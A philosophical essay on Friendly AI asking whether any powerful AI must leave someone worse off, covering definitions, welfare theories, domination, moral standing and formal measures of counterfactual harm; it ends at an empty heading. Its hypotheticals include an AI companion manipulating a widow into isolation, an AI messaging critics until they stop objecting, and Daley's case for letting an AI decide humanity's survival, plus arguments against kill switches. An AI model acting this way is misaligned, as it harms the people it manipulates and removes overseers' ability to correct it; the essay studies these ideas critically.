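# Friendly AI and the people it harms: friendly to whom, and must someone always lose?

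## What "Friendly AI" means and what the objection claims

Friendly AI is a term for advanced artificial intelligence that benefits human beings and does not harm them. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An early objection is that people want incompatible things, so an AI powerful enough to change the world will leave some of them worse off, and those people will not find it friendly. The strong form of this objection is that nobody could build a Friendly AI even in principle, because no course of action is friendly to everyone.

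### The 2001 definition

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He included systems far beyond that point because he expected AI to surpass human ability, perhaps very quickly.

The definition concerns an AI's behaviour and leaves its inner workings open. Yudkowsky did not want the word to commit designers to any particular mechanism, such as copying the instincts behind human friendship. LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a wiki entry on the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, explains that the capital F marks a technical term, and that a Friendly AI need not be personable, fun to spend time with or even sentient. Charm is also not enough to make an AI Friendly. A system that ran a continent's power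 grid well could qualify without ever talking to anyone.

"Benefit" and "harm" are vague words. In the FAQ attached to his document, Yudkowsky used more everyday terms and defined Friendliness as the set of actions, behaviours and outcomes that a human would view as benevolent rather than malevolent, or nice rather than malicious. He had in mind an AI that does what you ask as long as this hurts nobody else, and that causes no involuntary pain, death, alteration or violation of personal space.

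Yudkowsky proposed a minimal test to answer the objection that morality is relative, so that one person's benevolence is another's malice. If 95% of the Earth's population agree that an AI wiping out the human species would be bad from their own personal viewpoint, the programmers have at least one definite target, even if philosophers dispute the finer points of meaning. He drew a comparison with computer mice and keyboards, which hardly anyone confuses, even though a clever arguer can twist a description of one until it fits the other. Elsewhere in the document he guessed that at least 95% would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The figure is his supposition about what people would answer, as he did not survey anyone.

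The test settles the case of extinction because extinction sets almost nobody against anybody else. Each person would lose her own life and everyone she cares about, so people can answer from their personal viewpoints and still agree. Without that shared interest, the test yields no verdict. If an AI had to choose whether to send a river's water to farms or to a city, or whether to automate a trade that employs a million people, personal viewpoints would tend to divide according to who gains, and a 95% majority would be unlikely on either side. The FAQ's list of harms is not much help either, because losing a job or a customer is not clearly pain, death, alteration or a violation of personal space, although the person who loses it may well call it a harm. Even for extinction, the threshold falls short of unanimity, since 5% of the roughly six billion people alive in 2001, or about 300 million,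 could disagree.

Yudkowsky required more than agreement about extinction. People's answers also had to converge so far that whatever any individual could gain or lose from the questions still open would be tiny beside the gain that all humans share. If this demanding condition held, even a person who lost on every open question would come out well ahead overall. A successful AI would have to meet the condition, but stating it does not show that any AI could.

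### Unfriendly AI, and the move to "alignment"

As a technical term, "unfriendly AI" has come to mean something narrower than any AI that is not friendly. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes it as an AI that could do great harm to humanity and has goals that causing such harm would serve. Such an AI need not be hostile. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, regardless of the people it harms.

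Some things are neither Friendly nor unFriendly. Yudkowsky's short later entry, *Friendly AI*, gives a rock and a "genie" that considers only short-term objectives as examples. LessWrong adds systems too weak to count as superintelligences, and systems whose effects depend on how their operators use them. So even if leaving a single person worse off were enough to stop an AI from being Friendly, the AI would not necessarily belong with the paperclip maximizer. An AI that lowers some landlords' rents and an AI that kills everyone are both "unfriendly" to somebody, and using the same word for both makes the objection sound more alarming than its argument warrants.

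In the same late entry, Yudkowsky calls "Friendly AI" an old term for advanced AI that has been successfully aligned with some idealized version of humane values, such as what people would want if they knew more and thought better. "Aligned" is the newer word, and LessWrong dates the change from "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment" to around 2015. In an online discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one participant reports that drafts of MIRI's research agenda still had "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had "aligned AI" by 20 November. The participants disagree about who coined the new term. One recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested it to MIRI, but another asked Russell, who said he had not coined it. A reader quoted in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* explained the change by saying that "friendly" and "unfriendly" had confused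 people because their technical meaning was so far from the plain one.

The newer term, "alignment", is also ambiguous. The forum post *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates two of its meanings, aimability and goalcraft. Aimability means getting an AI to do what its developer, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good, so a perfectly aimable AI could ruin its owner's competitors on request. Goalcraft means choosing goals for the AI that lead to the best outcomes. The objection that someone must always lose is about goalcraft, because even if engineers could make an AI pursue any goal they liked, there may be no goal whose pursuit would be friendly to everybody. "Friendly AI" is still the more useful term for discussing this objection, since it prompts people to ask who benefits.

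### Friendly to whom?

In early online discussions of Yudkowsky's proposals, critics pointed out that technophiles and luddites hope for different futures, as do capitalists and communists. They asked whose views an AI would weigh and how it would resolve the differences.

Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman made a fuller case in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis in 2011. "One cannot always be good to everyone at once," they wrote, adding that one often does not know how. In their milder example, a busy couple leaves a robot in charge of their young children, and a child makes the seemingly harmless request for ice cream. The robot knows something about the risks of fat and sugar, and of too little fat. It may also know that the child has already eaten his dinner, or that he is terribly sad. To guarantee his wellbeing, it would first have to answer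 open questions in medicine, child psychology, parenting and the law. In the graver example, a gunman is squeezing the trigger with his weapon at another person's head, and an armed robot has a split second to act and can stop him only by shooting. Both shooting and standing by violate Yudkowsky's principle, which, as they quote it, includes trying to do something about the harms that an AI sees happening.

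The ice cream case is mainly about the difficulty of knowing what is good for one child. Nobody in the story has to lose for somebody else to gain. The gunman case is a real conflict between two people. It shows that some situations have no option that spares everyone, but it cannot show that this is true of all situations. Keiper and Schulman create the conflict by stipulating that no technical alternative exists, but a more capable robot might have disarmed the man earlier.

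Keiper and Schulman also argue that weighing outcomes against one another requires both great powers of prediction and certainty and consensus about what each outcome is worth, and that people lack this consensus. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had tried to narrow this kind of disagreement. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight violently over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer, so a Friendly traffic controller could find out which side is safer and act on the answer. Some real disputes are surely like this, but Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in such terms. Much of Keiper and Schulman's objection therefore still stands for real issues.

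### Three claims in one

The objection is easier to assess if we separate its parts. I use "AI policy" to mean a settled way for an AI to act, or for people to build, restrict or share AI, that affects many people at once.

1. Every policy has objectors: whatever an AI does, somebody will judge it unfriendly.
2. Every policy has losers: whatever an AI does, somebody will be worse off.
3. An AI with losers is not friendly.

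If someone always loses, and an AI that creates losers cannot be friendly, then no AI can be friendly. The claim about objectors adds nothing to this argument unless a person's judging an AI unfriendly makes it unfriendly. Yudkowsky did not think it does. He wrote that if 95% of humanity agree that an equal split is fair, and the other 5% each think it fairer to receive the entire Solar System, the 5% do not change the result. They would object, but on his account the AI would still be Friendly.

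Four concepts help distinguish the claims. A person's preference is her ranking of one outcome above another. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her. The two often differ, as when a smoker prefers to keep smoking even though it shortens his life. A feasible option is one that somebody could carry out with the resources, knowledge and time available. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

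Suppose a town is considering letting an AI control its traffic lights. Three residents commute, and for simplicity, the lights affect their welfare only by changing how long their journeys take. The figures below are invented and show minutes per journey.

| Resident | Old lights | AI, gentle setting | AI, fast setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 27 | 22 |
| Ben | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Carla | 40 | 38 | 33 |

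The gentle setting is a Pareto improvement on the old lights, since all three residents get to work sooner. Ben still objects because he thinks machines should not direct traffic, and he would gladly give up the minute he saves to stop them. Ana objects to keeping the old lights. So every option has an objector, even though no one loses under the gentle setting.

This result depends on the assumption that only minutes count. If living under machine control itself makes Ben's life worse, he loses as well as objects. On a theory that equates welfare with getting what one prefers, objecting and losing are much harder to distinguish.

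Suppose the gentle setting is not feasible, perhaps because the junctions are too close together. The only possible change is then the fast setting, which saves Ana eight minutes and Carla seven but delays Ben by one. Every available change therefore leaves someone worse off than under the old lights. Whether keeping the old lights also has losers depends on the baseline, which is the situation we compare each person's position with. Ben may never notice the extra minute, and he would then lose without objecting.

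Someone can accept every number in the table and still deny that the AI is unfriendly. Few people would call a human traffic engineer unfriendly for choosing the same timings, or a nurse for treating the sicker patient first. To conclude that the AI is unfriendly because Ben loses a minute, a critic must also assume that being friendly to people means never leaving any of them worse off by any amount. The 2001 definition does not settle whether that assumption is right, because "human-benefiting" can mean benefiting humans taken together or benefiting each human. The fast setting meets the first reading but fails the second, since Ben loses a minute of his morning.

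Ben's loss seems acceptable partly because it is so small, though. If the AI shortened the other journeys by having his house demolished for a wider road, many people who didn't mind him losing a minute would take his side and want to know what he was getting in return.

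## Friendly to whom, and in whose judgement

On its fast setting, the traffic AI helps Ana and delays Ben, so asking whether it is friendly without saying to whom leaves out part of the question. Yudkowsky described this kind of omission in a 2008 post, *2-Place and 1-Place Words*. He imagines Fred, an artist whose pulp magazine covers show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Fred assumes that the monster finds her attractive because she is attractive. But attractiveness depends on the admirer as well as the person admired. In mathematical terms, it is a function of two arguments, which takes an admirer and a person and returns a number. Fred treats it as a function of the person alone. This is like asking whether a building is on the left or the right side of the road without saying which way the traveller is going.

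The puzzle disappears once we specify the admirer. The woman might score 5 by Fred's rule and 0.01 by the monster's, and everyone, including Fred and the monster, can accept both figures. Programmers call filling in one argument at a time "currying". If you give "plus" only the number 2, you get a function that adds 2 to any number. If you give "attractiveness" only Fred, you get a fixed rule for scoring people, which happens to be the rule Fred uses.

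Whether an AI is friendly depends on the person and the standard. By the standard of minutes saved, the traffic AI is friendly to Ana and unfriendly to Ben. These verdicts don't contradict each other, so they don't show that the idea of Friendly AI is confused. But the idea is incomplete until somebody explains how to get from many verdicts about individuals to a single verdict about the AI. Agreeing on the figures isn't enough, because Ana and Ben can accept each other's and still disagree about which setting the town should choose.

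### Four standards

Suppose an AI doctor treats a woman called Dora for back pain. Its designers built it to help patients, and it tries to. It prescribes a new drug that ends her pain, and she is delighted, but the drug also slowly damages her kidneys, a side effect that nobody has discovered yet.

The AI is friendly to her in its aims, since it is trying to do her good, but unfriendly in its effect on her interests, because failing kidneys will probably harm her more than the relief helps her. She now judges it friendly. If she were well informed, she would stop taking the drug and probably ask for another doctor, although she might forgive the AI because it meant well.

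People who write about Friendly AI often think of friendliness in terms of the AI's aims. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, describes the Friendly AI problem as roughly how to ensure that AI remains sympathetic to humanity and takes account of our interests. The 2001 definition is about actions, so the AI doctor's good intentions would not be enough to satisfy it.

Aims and interests are objective standards, because Dora's opinion does not settle whether the AI meets them. She could be wrong about what the AI is trying to do, and she is wrong about what it is doing to her body. Her present judgement is a subjective standard. If she sincerely finds the AI friendly, it is friendly by this standard, whatever her laboratory results show. Informed judgement is harder to classify. It depends on her values, so another patient with the same kidneys might judge differently.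 But it is not an opinion she holds now, and she can be mistaken about what she would think if she knew more. Computing it is also a difficult problem.

Daley (2021), in *Two arguments against human-friendly AI*, draws a similar line between an AI that acts on what humans believe to be in their interest and one that acts on what really is. He sees a difficulty with each. People who give an AI the goals they believe in cannot foresee all the ways a much cleverer system might pursue them. Designers who want an AI to serve people's real interests would apparently have to discover the correct theory of human wellbeing first.

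### What makes a person better off

Philosophers commonly sort theories of wellbeing into three groups. Suppose an AI companion tells Carl, an unpublished novelist, that thousands of strangers love his book. The AI invents fan letters, but nobody has read the book. Carl never finds out and is happy for the rest of his life.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, so they think that Carl is doing very well and that the deception in itself does not harm him. Their standard is still objective in one sense, since a person can be wrong about what will make him happy. Carl might, for example, turn down a holiday he would have loved.

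Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. Carl wants readers, and believing he has them does not satisfy that want, so the AI has failed him without his noticing. The standard is his own desires, but whether they are satisfied depends on the facts, not on what he believes. Some desire theorists count only the desires he would have if he were well informed. On their version, what is in his interests is nearly the same as what he would judge to be in his interests if he knew more.

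Objective-list theorists believe that some things, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not he wants them. Carl has achieved little and is badly mistaken about his own life, so on most such lists he is doing poorly. This view separates welfare from opinion most sharply, because it implies that an AI could benefit someone who would reject its help even if he were fully informed.

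The number of losers depends partly on which theory of wellbeing we use. Ben, for example, objects to the gentle traffic setting. A hedonist counts him as a loser only if his irritation outweighs the benefit of the minute he saves. A desire theorist counts him and many other objectors as losers, unless she excludes desires about matters beyond a person's own life, as many desire theorists do. For an objective-list theorist, it depends on whether having a say in how the town is run belongs on the list.

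### Losing and objecting

Since people can lose without objecting and object without losing, there are four combinations.

In the first case, a man with a dangerous infection refuses treatment from an AI hospital because he distrusts machines, and the hospital treats him anyway. He recovers within a week and is probably better off on all three theories, but he stays angry for years. Yudkowsky's list of things a Friendly AI does not do includes causing involuntary alteration, so the AI may well fail by that list despite the cure. Yudkowsky also asks whether a doctor is unfriendly if he gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has requested it with informed consent. He leaves the question open, but it suggests that consent can excuse even a killing, in which case a lack of consent might make a cure unfriendly. The man may be angry only that the AI overrode him, and if control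 over his own body is part of his welfare, the treatment also made him worse off in that respect.

In the second case, an AI companion earns money from subscriptions. Over two years it talks a widow out of seeing her friends, because she spends more when she is lonely. She doesn't object, and she calls it the best friend she has ever had. On a desire theory or an objective-list theory of wellbeing, she is very likely worse off, and a hedonist will agree if her friends gave her more joy than the companion does.

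In the third case, the town follows the AI's advice and demolishes Ben's house to widen a road, paying him half of what the house was worth. He knows what he has lost and says so. In the fourth, Ana gets to work sooner and is pleased. The table gives the likely verdict on the AI in each case.

| Person | AI's aims | Effect on interests | Present judgement | Informed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
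| Patient who resents his cure | Friendly | Friendly | Unfriendly | Probably friendly |
| Widow with the AI companion | Indifferent to her | Unfriendly | Friendly | Unfriendly |
| Ben without his house | Friendly to the town | Unfriendly | Unfriendly | Probably unfriendly |
| Ana on the fast setting | Friendly to the town | Friendly | Friendly | Friendly |

The objectors are the patient and Ben, while the losers are the widow and Ben. Counting complaints to estimate the number of losers would wrongly include the patient and miss the widow. An AI could also reduce the number of objectors without helping anybody, by treating people like Ben the way the companion treats the widow.

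### The kind master

The patient got well but had no power to refuse. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that we would all be in a similar position under a superintelligent AI, however kind it was. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if computers got control, we would survive at their sufferance, and with luck "they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow objects to having an owner at all, whereas most people who worry about this prospect try to make sure that the owner will be a good one.

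He takes his account of freedom from Philip Pettit, a defender of republicanism. On a more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody prevents them from doing what they want, so a pet with the run of the house is free. For republicans, freedom requires not being dominated. According to Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can interfere at will and nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A well-ordered democracy interferes with its citizens by taxing them, but it does not dominate them, because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. A pet can do neither. Even if its owner is never unkind, it runs and plays only for as long as the owner allows.

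Sparrow's argument exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's early descriptions of friendly conduct. One of Yudkowsky's short summaries included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". An AI could prevent every act of coercion on Earth, commit none itself and still have the power to coerce anyone. Yudkowsky also advised designers to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. He wanted an AI that would stay benevolent without constraints, and he expected a finished Friendly AI to be independent of its programmers rather than simply take their orders. From a republican point of view, such an AI would be a master even if it stayed benevolent, because nobody could stop it from using its power.

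Sparrow considers two ways out. In one, the AI serves as an executive that asks people what they want, listens to their deliberations and carries out the result. He sees some merit in this, but argues that the AI's power is compatible with liberty only if people can check it when the AI's reasons don't convince them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that humans could not check a superintelligence.

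Alternatively, designers might guarantee that the AI never wants to act against human interests. Sparrow answers that the AI could still act against them if it wanted to. He argues that people would be free only if it could not, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence and is unsure whether a machine with that limit would be a genuine agent. He adds that fixed motives would be dangerous if the AI's idea of our interests differed from ours.

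If Sparrow is right, a superintelligence could improve everyone's health, income and happiness and still deprive them all of freedom from domination. Whether this loss would make them worse off depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would count only the anxiety of living at a master's mercy, which Sparrow expects we might well feel. He imagines humans working to please the AI as dogs and cats work to please us. If freedom from domination belongs on an objective list, even a satisfied beneficiary like Ana loses a part of her welfare, though she might still be better off overall. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he wants them to recognise the prospect as a threat.

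A defender of Friendly AI can reply that "it could if it wanted to" proves too much. A democracy's army could seize power if enough of its officers wanted to, and almost anyone's neighbours could overpower her if they all agreed to, yet few republicans conclude that nobody has ever been free. People are secure because such acts are hard to organise and likely to fail, and this security comes in degrees. Domination by an AI would then come in degrees too, and designers could reduce it by letting people appeal against the AI's decisions, amend its goals or shut it down. The town can switch off its traffic controller, so Sparrow's argument hardly applies there.

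The reply is much weaker for an AI so capable that none of these measures would work, since a single mind has no officers who could dissent. Even then, some people might be less dominated than they are now. Sparrow observes that many women and employees already know what it is like when another person can interfere with them at whim. A bonded labourer might reasonably prefer a benevolent AI to her present employer, although the AI, unlike her employer, might never die.

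### When approval proves little

An AI that goes by people's interests may override those people in the name of their own good, as the hospital did. An alternative is to count an AI as friendly to a person if she thinks it is, though her approval may be poor evidence of friendliness because of how it came about.

People form adaptive preferences when they trim their wants to fit what they can get, as the fox in Aesop's fable does when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose an AI plans schools in a region where girls have never had any, and it asks the women there what they want. Many answer that reading is not for women and that they are content. An AI that builds schools only for boys is friendly to them by their present judgement. An AI can therefore win approval more easily from people who have learned to expect little.

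An AI should not dismiss every preference with this kind of history. A climber who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has also adapted, and an AI would not help her by insisting that she really wants to climb. A fairer test is whether a person would keep the preference after learning how she came by it and getting a real choice. This replaces present judgement with informed judgement. Some of the women would surely then ask for schools. Others might not, and it would be hard to tell whether they were expressing their own values or repeating what they had grown up hearing.

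An AI could also win approval by changing people. Daley expects a superintelligence to be extremely persuasive. It might use logic, appeals to emotional weakness, threats or brute force, and he thinks people would absorb its values as children absorb those of adults. He supports this with classic experiments on obedience and conformity, such as Milgram's. Those experiments tested how humans respond to other humans, so they support his prediction about AI only by analogy. Daley welcomes the effect if the AI has good values, but an AI with bad values could use the same methods.

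Imagine a village of 100 adults, 60 of whom approve of the AI that runs it. The AI could win over 30 of the critics by fixing what they complain about. Or it could send the same 30 people well-chosen messages until they stopped minding. Either way, 90 people end up approving. If their judgement at the end is all that counts, the AI is equally friendly in both cases.

In the second case, the AI has got its critics to judge it by a different rule, and its score by their original rule has not improved. Continuing to score the AI by the judgements people held before it influenced them would be one remedy, but it is too strict because it treats teaching like manipulation. If a man who disliked opera learned from the AI to love it, his new pleasure would not count towards the AI's score.

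Yudkowsky's objection to involuntary alteration comes closer, but persuasion works through people's wills. The widow agreed each time to cancel lunch with a friend, but she never agreed to the companion's method, and she would have refused if it had described its plan in advance. The opera lover would have had no reason to refuse. We can separate these two cases by asking whether people would have accepted the method beforehand, but this test would fail if the AI had already made them trusting enough to accept anything, because approval is weaker evidence of friendliness the more the AI has done to produce it.

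### Who has standing

A being has standing if its interests count when we judge whether an AI is friendly. The 2001 definition mentions only humans. Yudkowsky even used "cat-valuing AIs" as an example of what a workable definition must distinguish from Friendly ones. Elsewhere in the same document, he wrote that the goals of "sentient beings", a wider class, must have some validity. But his Friendly AI would draw its values from what human minds have in common, so it would help cats only as far as humans care about them.

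The philosopher Peter Singer thinks we should worry less about whether AI is friendly to us than about whether it will promote the wellbeing of all the sentient beings it encounters, including itself. He points out that when humans evolved superior intelligence, it was good for humans but bad for chimpanzees.

Daley argues for what he calls impartial AI, which would give weight to every moral patient, meaning any being that deserves moral consideration for its own sake. He holds that any being that can suffer qualifies. He reasons that humans have responsibilities to all the moral patients their actions can affect, so if they can build more than one kind of AI, they should, other things being equal, build the kind that better respects the interests of all moral patients. A humans-only AI would protect animals only when doing so was useful to people. It might exterminate dangerous bears, lions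 and sharks and replace them with docile versions to preserve the biodiversity that people value.

Daley adopts a sliding scale, on which beings with richer mental lives deserve more consideration, and his argument allows that humans deserve the most. He denies only that humans should come first no matter what. His case is more vulnerable in assuming that there are species-neutral moral facts, which a superintelligence could discover and act on. If there are no such facts, someone still has to decide how much a hen's suffering weighs against a person's livelihood. Daley admits that people often don't know how to balance even human interests against one another.

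Counting animals also restricts which standards we can use. A hen can suffer and try to escape what hurts it, but it has no opinion about whether an AI is friendly. Nor is it clear what a hen would think if it were well informed. Only the objective standards can therefore cover animals, chiefly through their interest in not suffering.

Future people will form their opinions too late to influence the decisions that shape their lives. They could claim a habitable planet, a share of its resources and some freedom to revise the values that the present generation builds into its machines. An AI policy may also affect who is born, which makes it harder to say that the policy leaves any future person worse off.

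Digital minds, meaning conscious AIs or simulations of brains, could speak for themselves. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* gives a short argument on their behalf. Its premises are that beings that do not differ in any relevant respect deserve similar moral consideration, and that some possible AIs do not differ from humans in any relevant respect. The conclusion is that those AIs deserve moral consideration similar to ours. Most critics would presumably attack the second premise, for example by saying that no machine could be conscious. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that any existing AI qualifies.

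Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, would grant personhood at least to robots that run a brain simulation, and says he would never allow a kill switch on his own robots. He finds the idea of human-friendliness too anthropocentric and complains that it treats AI agents as "exceptionally well behaving pets". Sparrow makes the reverse complaint, that humans would be the pets. If an AI has standing, a shutdown button that protects humans from domination also gives them arbitrary power over the AI.

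An obvious objection is that widening the circle creates new human losers. In one respect, it must make losses harder to avoid. Any change that harms no human and no animal also harms no human, but some changes that harm no human do harm animals. So when we give standing to more beings, the set of changes that harm nobody can shrink and can never grow. Suppose an AI finds a way to make eggs cheaper by packing hens more tightly, and every person gains, farmers included. This is a Pareto improvement if only humans count, but it has billions of losers if hens count too. An AI that gives hens enough weight will choose roomier barns instead, leaving some farmers and shoppers worse off than they would have been with tighter packing.

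Daley would answer that the hens were losing all along and nobody was counting them. He also thinks an impartial AI would be more likely to find solutions that suit every species. Perhaps it could make an egg substitute so good and cheap that hardly anyone would miss real eggs, though egg farmers would still need another living.

Humans could lose far more under his second argument, which is that by driving species extinct we may have prevented the evolution of beings morally equal or superior to ourselves. Daley concludes that people should build an impartial AI and let it decide whether humans continue to exist, and with how much freedom. He answers the objection that humans have a right of self-defence by saying that a large enough good can outweigh rights. But this argument depends on beings that may never evolve, and assumes that humans would stand in their way, while the people at risk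 are already alive. We can accept that a hen's suffering counts without accepting that a hypothetical successor species has a claim to our place. Somebody who pays more for eggs so that hens can have more room loses a little money and might be persuaded that the AI was right, but it would be much harder to persuade her that an AI was friendly if its makers had left it free to decide that she should not exist.

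## When a person counts as a loser

Whether a person counts as a loser depends on the baseline, and more facts about her finances won't settle the question. Suppose a box of eggs cost £3 last year. With an AI running the farms, a box now costs £2.50 from roomy barns and would cost £2 from crowded ones. A shopper who pays the higher price so that hens can have more room is 50p worse off than she could have been, but 50p better off than she was a year ago.

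On most accounts, harming people involves making them worse off than they would be in some other situation. Any claim about harm therefore seems to need a baseline, including Yudkowsky's requirement that a Friendly AI not harm humans.

*What it means for an event to harm* uses a baseline in the past, which suits sudden injuries such as the loss of a leg. But a simple before-and-after comparison works badly for slow decline. Suppose a man with a wasting disease could walk five kilometres last year. After treatment by an AI he can walk three, but without it he could walk only one. He is worse off than he was last year, even though the AI has only helped him.

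### What would otherwise have happened

The more common choice is the counterfactual comparative account, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. The man with the wasting disease would have been worse off without the AI, so it benefited him. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) lists five serious objections to this account, three of which affect how we count the losers from AI.

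The counterfactual test has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause brings about a harm that another would have caused anyway. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The test therefore implies, absurdly, that the heart attack did not harm him. A similar problem arises if two firms have each built a system that can do a translator's job. The first firm's system replaces her on Monday, but if it hadn't, the second firm's system would have replaced her on Tuesday. By the counterfactual test, the first firm has harmed her only by a day's lost wages and the second has not harmed her at all, though she has lost her career. A developer who says that a rival would have built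 the same thing anyway is relying on this feature of the test.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a version of the counterfactual comparison designed to handle such cases. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes the problem to judging every act by the same criterion, when only some alternatives are relevant. Others think no repair has worked so far. But the problem matters less for counting losers than for assigning blame. An AI policy can cover both firms, and if a law had stopped both, the translator would still have her job. She is a loser under the policy even if we cannot say which firm harmed her.

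Under the account, it is also difficult to distinguish harm from a mere failure to benefit. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which few people believe. Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, counts such examples among the most serious challenges to the account. If withholding any benefit is a harm, then almost any AI policy would make any particular person a loser, because it could have given her a little more.

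The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the non-identity problem, which concerns people who owe their existence to the choice we are judging. Suppose a government lets AI companies drain a region's groundwater to cool their machines. The resulting economic boom changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A century later, Noor is born there. Her life is hard because water is scarce, but it is worth living. If the government had protected the water, her great-grandparents would probably never have met, and she would not exist. She would not have been better off without the policy, so on the counterfactual account it did not harm her. The same is true of nearly everyone else in her generation.

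One response is to accept that the policy has no victims and condemn it anyway, because the people who would have lived instead would have had better lives. Another is to stop comparing and say that we harm people whenever we cause them pain, disease or some other bad condition, so Noor's thirst would be enough to count as harm. But a thief who steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot has surely harmed her, although she is still rich and in no bad condition. A policy could also pass the counterfactual test by ruining the distant future so thoroughly that nobody who would otherwise have lived then is ever born, so "no losers" is a poor guarantee for future people.

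### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula that an AI system could use. It measures the harm an action did to one person, given the outcome:

```
h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}
```

The sign Σ means we add the terms for every possible outcome y′. (The original has an integral, which also covers outcomes that vary continuously.) The other symbols are as follows.

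- a is the action that the agent took, such as giving a drug.
- x is the context, meaning facts that the action cannot change, such as the patient's age.
- y is the outcome that followed, such as recovery or death.
- ā, an a with a bar over it, is the default action. This is the baseline.
- Y_ā is the outcome that would have followed if the agent had taken the default action instead.
- M is a causal model, a set of equations showing how each variable depends on its causes, with probabilities for hidden factors such as an unknown allergy.
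- P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y; M) is the probability, according to the model, that the default action would have led to y′, given everything that did happen.
- U is how good the result is for the person, by her own preferences.

The subtraction measures how much better off she would have been under the default action. If she would have been worse off, the result is negative and "max" replaces it with zero, so chances of having helped her do not cancel chances of having hurt her.

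Richens and colleagues apply the formula to two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Either way, 80% of patients recover. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 would have had a 50% chance of recovering untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

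Treatment 1 saves 300 patients in every 1,000 and kills nobody who would have lived without treatment, while treatment 2 saves 400 and kills 100 others who would have lived. Benefit minus harm is the same for both, and Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An AI that maximised expected utility would be indifferent between the treatments, even though only treatment 2 has losers.

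"Counterfactual Harm" proposes subtracting a penalty, λh, from the person's utility, where h is the harm and λ sets how much worse it is to cause a loss than to forgo an equal gain. In a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, taking slightly less than the most effective dose cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. This is one drug in a simple model, but it shows that most of the harm can sometimes be avoided with little loss of benefit. The paper also proves that, under fairly weak conditions, an AI whose objective depends only on actions and their outcomes will choose needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even after retraining there. To avoid creating losers reliably, an AI must also reason about what would otherwise have happened to people.

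The formula takes the default action as given, so somebody has to choose it, and the choice often depends on what people owe each other. Consider a doctor and a passing stranger who each do nothing while a patient dies. If clinical guidelines require the doctor to give treatment 1, Richens and colleagues compare the result with treatment 1 and conclude that she harmed her patient. The stranger has no duty of care, so they compare the result with doing nothing and conclude that he did not harm the patient. By the same reasoning, keeping your own golf clubs does no harm, but a shop clerk who keeps clubs that a customer has paid for harms the customer.

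Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption by holding other people's behaviour fixed. If Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have done so, we can ask how Bob would have fared if Alice had not robbed him and Eve had still left him alone. By this measure, which they call path-specific harm, the firm that replaced the translator on Monday is responsible for the loss of her whole job. But they don't use it in every case. In one example, a thief takes $1 from a man before a better thief can take $2. In another, a woman shoots a prisoner to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet Richens and colleagues judge the theft by its direct harm and the shot by its overall effect, because this matches most people's intuitions. A company that builds a risky AI first because a more reckless rival is close behind would like to be judged by the overall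 effect, as the woman is, but its critics may be judging it by the direct harm, as with the thief.

We still cannot apply the formula to Noor, because we would need to know how well off she would have been under the default action, and there is no such number if she would never have existed.

### A default level of welfare

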